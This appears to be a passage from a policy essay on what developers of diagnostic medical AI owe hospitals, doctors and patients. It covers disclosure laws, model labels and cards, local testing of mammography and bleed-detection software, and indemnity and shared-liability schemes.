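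Published studies are another source of evidence, and a larger share of products now have them. In 2021, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed research on 100 radiology products sold in Europe and found none for 64 of them, as reported in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*. When some of the same researchers checked 173 products a few years later, about two-thirds had at least one such study. Most of the research in the first survey measured diagnostic accuracy, and only 18 of the 100 products had evidence beyond that, such as an effect on doctors' decisions or on patients. A hospital could therefore know a tool's sensitivity but have no evidence about whether its doctors would catch the tool's errors.

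### What the patient has to be told

American doctors have no general federal duty to tell patients that AI contributed to a diagnosis, and informed consent law probably doesn't create one either. I. Glenn Cohen concluded in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that existing doctrine would not usually require doctors to disclose the use of AI. Consent law concerns the risks and alternatives of a proposed treatment, and courts have rarely asked doctors to disclose every source they consulted before recommending it.

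Some states have also passed laws. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice is not required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover a score like Transpara's, because the software sends it to the radiologist, not the patient.

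Texas goes further. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, a practitioner may use AI for diagnosis but must review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. HB 149, a broader Texas law that took effect in January 2026, requires health-care providers to disclose AI used in relation to a service or treatment no later than the day they first provide that service or treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

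California waives the notice when a doctor has reviewed the message, apparently on the assumption that a message becomes the professional's own once a professional has checked it, while Texas entitles the patient to know about the AI even if a doctor reviewed its work. Neither state requires the doctor to give the software's error rate. If a radiologist in Texas calls a woman back after a high score, she should learn that AI played a part, but the radiologist need not tell her how often such scores are false alarms.

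## What should developers owe hospitals and doctors?

Developers could tell hospitals and doctors far more than the law now requires, but information protects patients only if it reaches someone who can act on it. For example, a table of the AI's sensitivity on different X-ray machines is very useful to the hospital that chose the machines but of little use to a radiologist partway through a morning's mammograms.

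### Who can act on what

| Recipient | What the developer discloses | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Accuracy by test site, machine and patient group | Choose a tool that suits its equipment and patients |
| Hospital | Known ways in which the tool fails | Rule out some uses, or add a second reading |
| Hospital | Version changes, before installation | Retest the tool and tell doctors what is different |
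| Hospital | Errors that other hospitals have reported | Look for the same errors in its own records |
| Hospital | A way to run the tool silently and export its scores | Measure accuracy on its own patients |
| Doctor | The intended patients | Leave the tool out of other patients' care |
| Doctor | A sentence or two on when the tool fails | Search harder in those cases |
| Doctor | A signal that this patient is outside the intended population | Decide without the tool |

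The hospital's list is longer because most of these problems affect many patients, and a hospital can deal with them once for everybody. American law offers some support for both parts of the table. In *Taylor*, the surgical robot case, the court required the manufacturer to warn the hospital, and under *Blackburn*, the kidney-test case, a warning to the doctor may have to include instructions.

Stating which patients the software is intended for would help in cases like Joshua Sampson's, but an automatic signal is better because doctors forget age ranges. The software could generate one from the image file, which usually records the patient's age and the make of the machine. The wording of the signal matters, though. When Jabbour and colleagues had software display "the model defers to you", clinicians missed more treatments than they did without AI. A message that gave the reason, such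 as "we have not tested this machine", might do less harm, but nobody seems to have tried it.

### A label, a card and a checklist

The oldest of the main proposals is a one-page label for doctors called "Model Facts", laid out like the product information for a drug. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*. The idea came from a question about a model that a team had built to predict which patients would die in hospital, so that doctors could discuss palliative care with them early. Somebody asked whether the model could also be used to decide who went to intensive care. The team saw the danger only when they remembered the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk.

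The label gives the model's name, version and location, what it predicts, how it calculates the risk, how accurate it is, and how to use it. The warnings are probably the most useful part. The example label, for a model that predicts sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), warns doctors not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. Sendak and colleagues also want a new label for each hospital, with accuracy figures from that hospital's patients. This would give doctors a local positive predictive value only if the hospital had measured one. A later template, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025), adds entries for monitoring the model and deciding when to update it.

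The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes hospitals and software companies, aimed its longer model card mainly at buyers. The published draft (CHAI, 2024) has fields for intended patients, risks, biases, training data, funding, maintenance, and test results on usefulness, fairness and safety. It comes with an example from Aidoc, whose software checks head scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's queue.

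Aidoc reports a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 94.8% on 220 scans from five American sites. Those percentages imply that 104 of the scans showed a bleed and that the software missed four of them. Because nearly half the scans showed a bleed, about 94% of the alarms in the study were correct. At a hospital where one scan in twenty showed a bleed, only about half of the same software's alarms would be correct. The card lists positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, among the study's measures but gives no figure for it.

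The other answers are also less informative than they look. Aidoc found no significant difference in accuracy by age, gender or location, but it had only four missed bleeds to compare, so it could hardly have found a difference in sensitivity. The company wrote "None" under known biases, although it had no data on the patients' race. It wrote under known risks that a missed bleed might make the radiologist lose time, but did not mention how the delay might affect the patient. It withheld the names of its data partners and the exact size of its training sets as proprietary.

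CHAI described the example as still under review, and an Aidoc employee had helped write the form. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page now presents the same card as the completed example in a public registry. The weakness is that developers fill in the cards themselves and nobody has to check them. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,111 model cards on the software-sharing site Hugging Face, found that only 17.4% had a section on limitations. Those cards cover AI of every kind, but developers of medical software have at least as much reason to say little about their products' faults.

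The third proposal, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, puts the work on hospitals. The Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, wrote it with CHAI. Its seven parts cover governance, patient privacy, data security, monitoring, incident reports, bias and training. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask how the developer tested it, which biases the developer looked for, and whether the developer will tune or test it on data like the hospital's own. The document recommends using CHAI's card to collect the answers.

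These are good questions, but the guidance does not require developers to answer them. In 2026 the Joint Commission also launched a voluntary certificate for hospitals that manage AI responsibly. The certification process does not vet individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A hospital could therefore earn the certificate for its procedures even if no outside body has tested its AI tools.

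### Does disclosure change decisions?

Nobody appears to have tested whether the label, the card or the guidance changes what doctors decide. Sendak and colleagues say their label needs rigorous testing. They also mention several randomised trials of "Drug Facts" boxes, which summarise a medicine's benefits and harms, so a trial of an AI label should be feasible.

The closest evidence comes from Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*. They asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments, "red" and "blue", for 12 imaginary patients with myeloma. The physicians first saw a clinical trial that favoured red, then a model's prediction for the individual patient, and finally a disclosure about how well the training data represented such patients and how the model had performed in outside tests.

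One of the patients was too frail for the trial and had kidney disease, which was rare in the training data. The model predicted that red would not extend the time he lived without his cancer progressing, and 23 of the 32 physicians switched to blue. When they learned that the training data included nobody like him, only three changed their choice again. For a similar patient, for whom the model also predicted more side effects on blue, nine changed their choice after the disclosure. The disclosure had some effect, but the influence of a model's prediction seems hard to undo once a doctor has seen it.

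The physicians who stayed with blue may not have been wrong, since the trial didn't fit the patient either. The disclosure also mixed bad news about the training data with good results from outside tests. One physician called the bad news "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance". Another became more confident because the developers had been honest. A developer that prints a warning beside an impressive accuracy figure may get the same reaction.

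The physicians were all 40 or younger, 29 were still in training, and they were choosing treatments rather than making diagnoses. Still, the result is a reason to put the disclosure before the prediction, as Hussain and colleagues suggest, and to have the software withhold its score when the patient is clearly unsuitable.

### A sample disclosure for mammography

Researchers have already published much of what a useful disclosure for Transpara would contain. The radiologist's part could fit on a small card. This sample uses the German results for version 1.7. Square brackets mark facts the developer would have to supply.

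| For the radiologist | |
|---|---|
| Use | Routine screening mammograms. Not for [ages, implants and other conditions without test results]. |
| Information it lacks | The woman's history and her earlier mammograms. |
| Score of 10 | About 1 in 12 women with this score had cancer. |
| Score below 10 | Doctors found cancer in 13 of 14,133 women with these scores. Search the whole image. |
| Known weakness | It gave a 10 to only 8 of 12 triple-negative cancers. This may be chance. |
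| On-screen signal | "No score: we have not tested this X-ray machine." |

The hospital's part would be longer and more technical.

| For the hospital | |
|---|---|
| Accuracy by machine | [Cancers flagged and missed on each model of X-ray machine, as numbers and percentages.] |
| Repeatability | One imitation tumour scored anywhere from 33 to 56 at typical settings. |
| Cut-off | A region score of 60 or more gives the exam a 10. |
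| Next version | Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers in Norway, up from 87.1%, but 11 cancers lost the top score. |
| Reported errors | [Number and type since release, with the version.] |
| Local test | [How to run the software silently, export every score and compare it with later diagnoses.] |

In a typical North American screening population, where about 4 women in 1,000 have cancer, the "1 in 12" would become about 1 in 22 if the software were equally accurate. The hospital would have to print its own figure, so the developer owes it the local test as well as the label.

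### Secrets, long labels and small hospitals

Developers object that detailed disclosure gives away trade secrets. A competitor could use a full account of the training data to build a rival product more cheaply, and developers may invest less if they can't protect that work. But a hospital mostly needs results, and nobody can copy a program from a list of the cancers it missed. Disclosing poor results on one brand of machine might reduce the developer's sales, but buyers ought to know about them.

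The names of the hospitals that supplied the data are a harder case. If a developer trained its software on a hospital's old images, a test on those images will make the software look more accurate than it is. The developer can solve this by telling each hospital, in confidence, whether its images were in the training data. Transpara's developer could also share its proprietary conversion table with hospitals in confidence.

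Long disclosures may also go unread, as the federal health-technology office argued when it abolished its list of 31 facts. In Hussain and colleagues' experiment, 20 of the 32 physicians couldn't correctly describe a validation procedure whose results they had just used. Patients seem fairly tolerant of short labels. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment, 64% of respondents disagreed that an AI label was too demanding to read, while 27% agreed. But those answers don't measure what people learned from the labels.

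The doctor's label should therefore be short, with the details left to the hospital's part. But developers have a legal reason to make the doctor's label long, because each extra warning may defeat a future lawsuit. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the label to one page and deciding which risks belong on it.

Small hospitals may not be able to use even a good disclosure. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) points out that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that small ones are more likely to buy a tool off the shelf and trust the seller. Of the hospitals that use AI, 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. Smaller clinics also have little bargaining power. Slides from CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, list "vendor contracts with limited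 negotiating power" among the centres' difficulties.

Even a hospital that can afford to test the software may see too few cancers in a year to measure its accuracy well. A hospital that reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year would see about 20 cancers if 4 women in 1,000 had the disease. If the software flagged 18 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. From one year's figures, the hospital could barely tell an excellent tool from one that misses about a third of cancers.

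The same hospital can easily notice a change in how often the software flags women. If about 8% normally get the top score, 500 exams should produce about 40 flags, and chance alone would rarely push the number outside 28 to 52. An equipment upgrade that tripled the rate would produce about 120. Five weeks of exams would reveal the problem. The developer could build this count into the software.

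Palmieri and colleagues think it wasteful for thousands of hospitals to evaluate the same tools separately. Hospitals can rely on state licences instead of examining every doctor themselves, but no agency licenses AI in this way. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to test products. The Biden administration was sympathetic to the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics fear that CHAI, a coalition full of large companies, would entrench those companies and act as an unofficial regulator. A public laboratory would avoid part of that problem, but taxpayers would have to pay for it. Either kind of laboratory could pool enough cancer cases to measure sensitivity properly, and each hospital could then do the cheaper job of watching for changes.

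### Does a warning just move the blame?

The more a developer discloses, the easier it becomes to blame the recipient. The learned-intermediary rule already works this way for doctors, and hospitals face a similar risk. Hospitals must check that their doctors are competent, and a patient could argue that they owe the same care when choosing software. A hospital that used a tool after being told it performed poorly on images from the hospital's own X-ray machine would find that choice hard to defend.

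Guidance can also shift blame. Palmieri and colleagues expect the Joint Commission's document to influence what courts regard as reasonable care. A doctor could cite it to argue that the hospital was responsible for testing the software. A hospital that couldn't afford the testing might then have trouble defending itself, although courts may take its resources into account.

But hospitals and doctors can still be sued when developers keep secrets, and they remain responsible for a tool whose weaknesses they don't know. They also lack evidence, such as error rates, that made mock jurors more lenient toward radiologists. The fairer answer is to count a disclosure in the developer's defence only if the recipient could realistically have acted on it. A warning not to use the software on an untested machine would then help the developer a lot. A warning that it misses some cancers at random would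 help little if the product had encouraged radiologists to search less carefully.

### After the sale

Besides providing information, developers should help monitor how their products perform. A hospital can see only its own patients, but a developer can compare results from all its customers and may notice a fault before any of them does. Aidoc says a team monitors its algorithms around the clock, checking among other things whether alerts are correct and how often they occur. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to discuss responsibility for monitoring when they negotiate the contract. This is sensible because otherwise each side may assume the other is doing it.

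The developer should also warn the hospital before an update and let it keep the old version while it tests the new one, unless the old one is dangerous. The developer should pass on reports of serious errors to every customer. The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to report such errors confidentially to an independent organisation, so that others can learn from them. That scheme is voluntary and protects the reporting hospital's identity, which should encourage reports. But nobody will know how many errors go unreported, so the reports can't be used to work out how common an error is.

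Developers and hospitals should also plan for the software's withdrawal. A developer can switch off faulty software much faster than a drug company can recall a drug from pharmacies, but a hospital that has come to rely on the software may then have too few radiologists to read every exam twice. The contract should state which results would trigger a withdrawal, who can order it, and how the hospital will manage afterwards. For help with drafting, hospitals can use the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), which includes sample contract language, questions for sellers and a chapter on the end of a product's life.

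### Who pays for a wrong output?

An indemnity clause is a promise by one party to cover another's losses, for example from a lawsuit. It can shift the damages away from the party a court holds liable. If a jury holds the developer liable for $1 million but the hospital has agreed to indemnify it, the hospital pays.

Sellers of medical software have long used such clauses. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda described in *JAMA* how contracts for health-records software protected the sellers from liability even when customers had followed the instructions. The justification was that clinicians, as learned intermediaries, should catch the software's mistakes, but it is unclear whether they can do so with opaque diagnostic AI.

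A fairer clause would make each party liable for what it controls. The developer would pay if the software performed worse than promised on suitable patients, and the hospital would pay if it used the software on unsuitable patients or ignored a warning to stop. Small hospitals are unlikely to win such terms on their own, so a legislature or a group of buyers would probably have to insist on them, much as Utah did in its agreement with Nolla.

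Digital Diagnostics has voluntarily gone further by accepting liability for its software's diagnoses and carrying malpractice insurance. The software, now called LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In 2018 the FDA authorised it to give a result without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or having another test in a year. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis.

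This works partly because the task is narrow and the company knows roughly how often its software is wrong. In the trial behind the authorisation, sensitivity was about 87% and specificity about 91%. An insurer can turn error rates into a price:

expected cost per exam = chance of a harmful error × chance of a successful claim × average payment

In an invented example, if software made one harmful error in 1,000 exams, one in 50 of those errors led to a successful claim, and the average payment were $500,000, claims would cost $10 per exam. A developer that had to pay this would save money by making its software more accurate, which a warning label doesn't do.

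The arrangement is harder to extend to software that advises a doctor, because the developer would also be paying for the doctor's mistakes. The developer could reasonably limit its promise to cases in which the doctor used the software as instructed. But if developers are liable only for autonomous software, they could escape liability by adding a doctor to approve the outputs, even if the doctor had no means of checking them.

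### Sharing liability

Under common-enterprise liability, courts would treat the developer, the hospital and the doctor as partners in a single activity and hold them jointly responsible for the harm it caused. The law professor David Vladeck suggested this approach for driverless cars in 2014, and other writers have applied it to medical AI.

Suppose software misses a cancer, a radiologist who saw its low score misses it too, and the patient's losses come to $1 million. Today, her claim against the developer may fail because it warned the radiologist, and her claim against the radiologist may fail because a competent colleague might also have missed the cancer. Under common-enterprise liability, she could collect the full amount from the developer, the hospital or the radiologist, and the three would then divide the bill among themselves. She wouldn't have to work out what happened inside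 an opaque program, and if the developer had gone bankrupt, the others would still have to pay.

The proposal is seriously difficult to apply to diagnosis because even good care misses disease. Radiologists in the Swedish trial missed about one cancer in five, even with Transpara's help. If the enterprise had to pay for every miss, it would be insuring women against cancer, and hospitals might give up screening. If the patient has to show that the miss was avoidable, the two sides are arguing about fault again, though she would no longer have to prove whose fault it was.

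Joint liability can also weaken the incentive to be careful. A hospital gains less from testing its software thoroughly if it must help pay for a developer's bad design. A small hospital might pay most of a judgment because it was the only defendant with insurance, and powerful developers could use indemnity clauses to shift their share onto customers.

Fixed rules for dividing the cost of compensation would answer some of these objections. The developer could pay for errors that recur across hospitals, and the hospital for unsuitable use and neglected monitoring. The case for making doctors pay is weakest, since they usually choose neither the software nor the way it presents its results. A doctor who ignored a visible mass or an on-screen warning should still be held responsible, but making a doctor pay for an output they had no way to check would not make the system safer.
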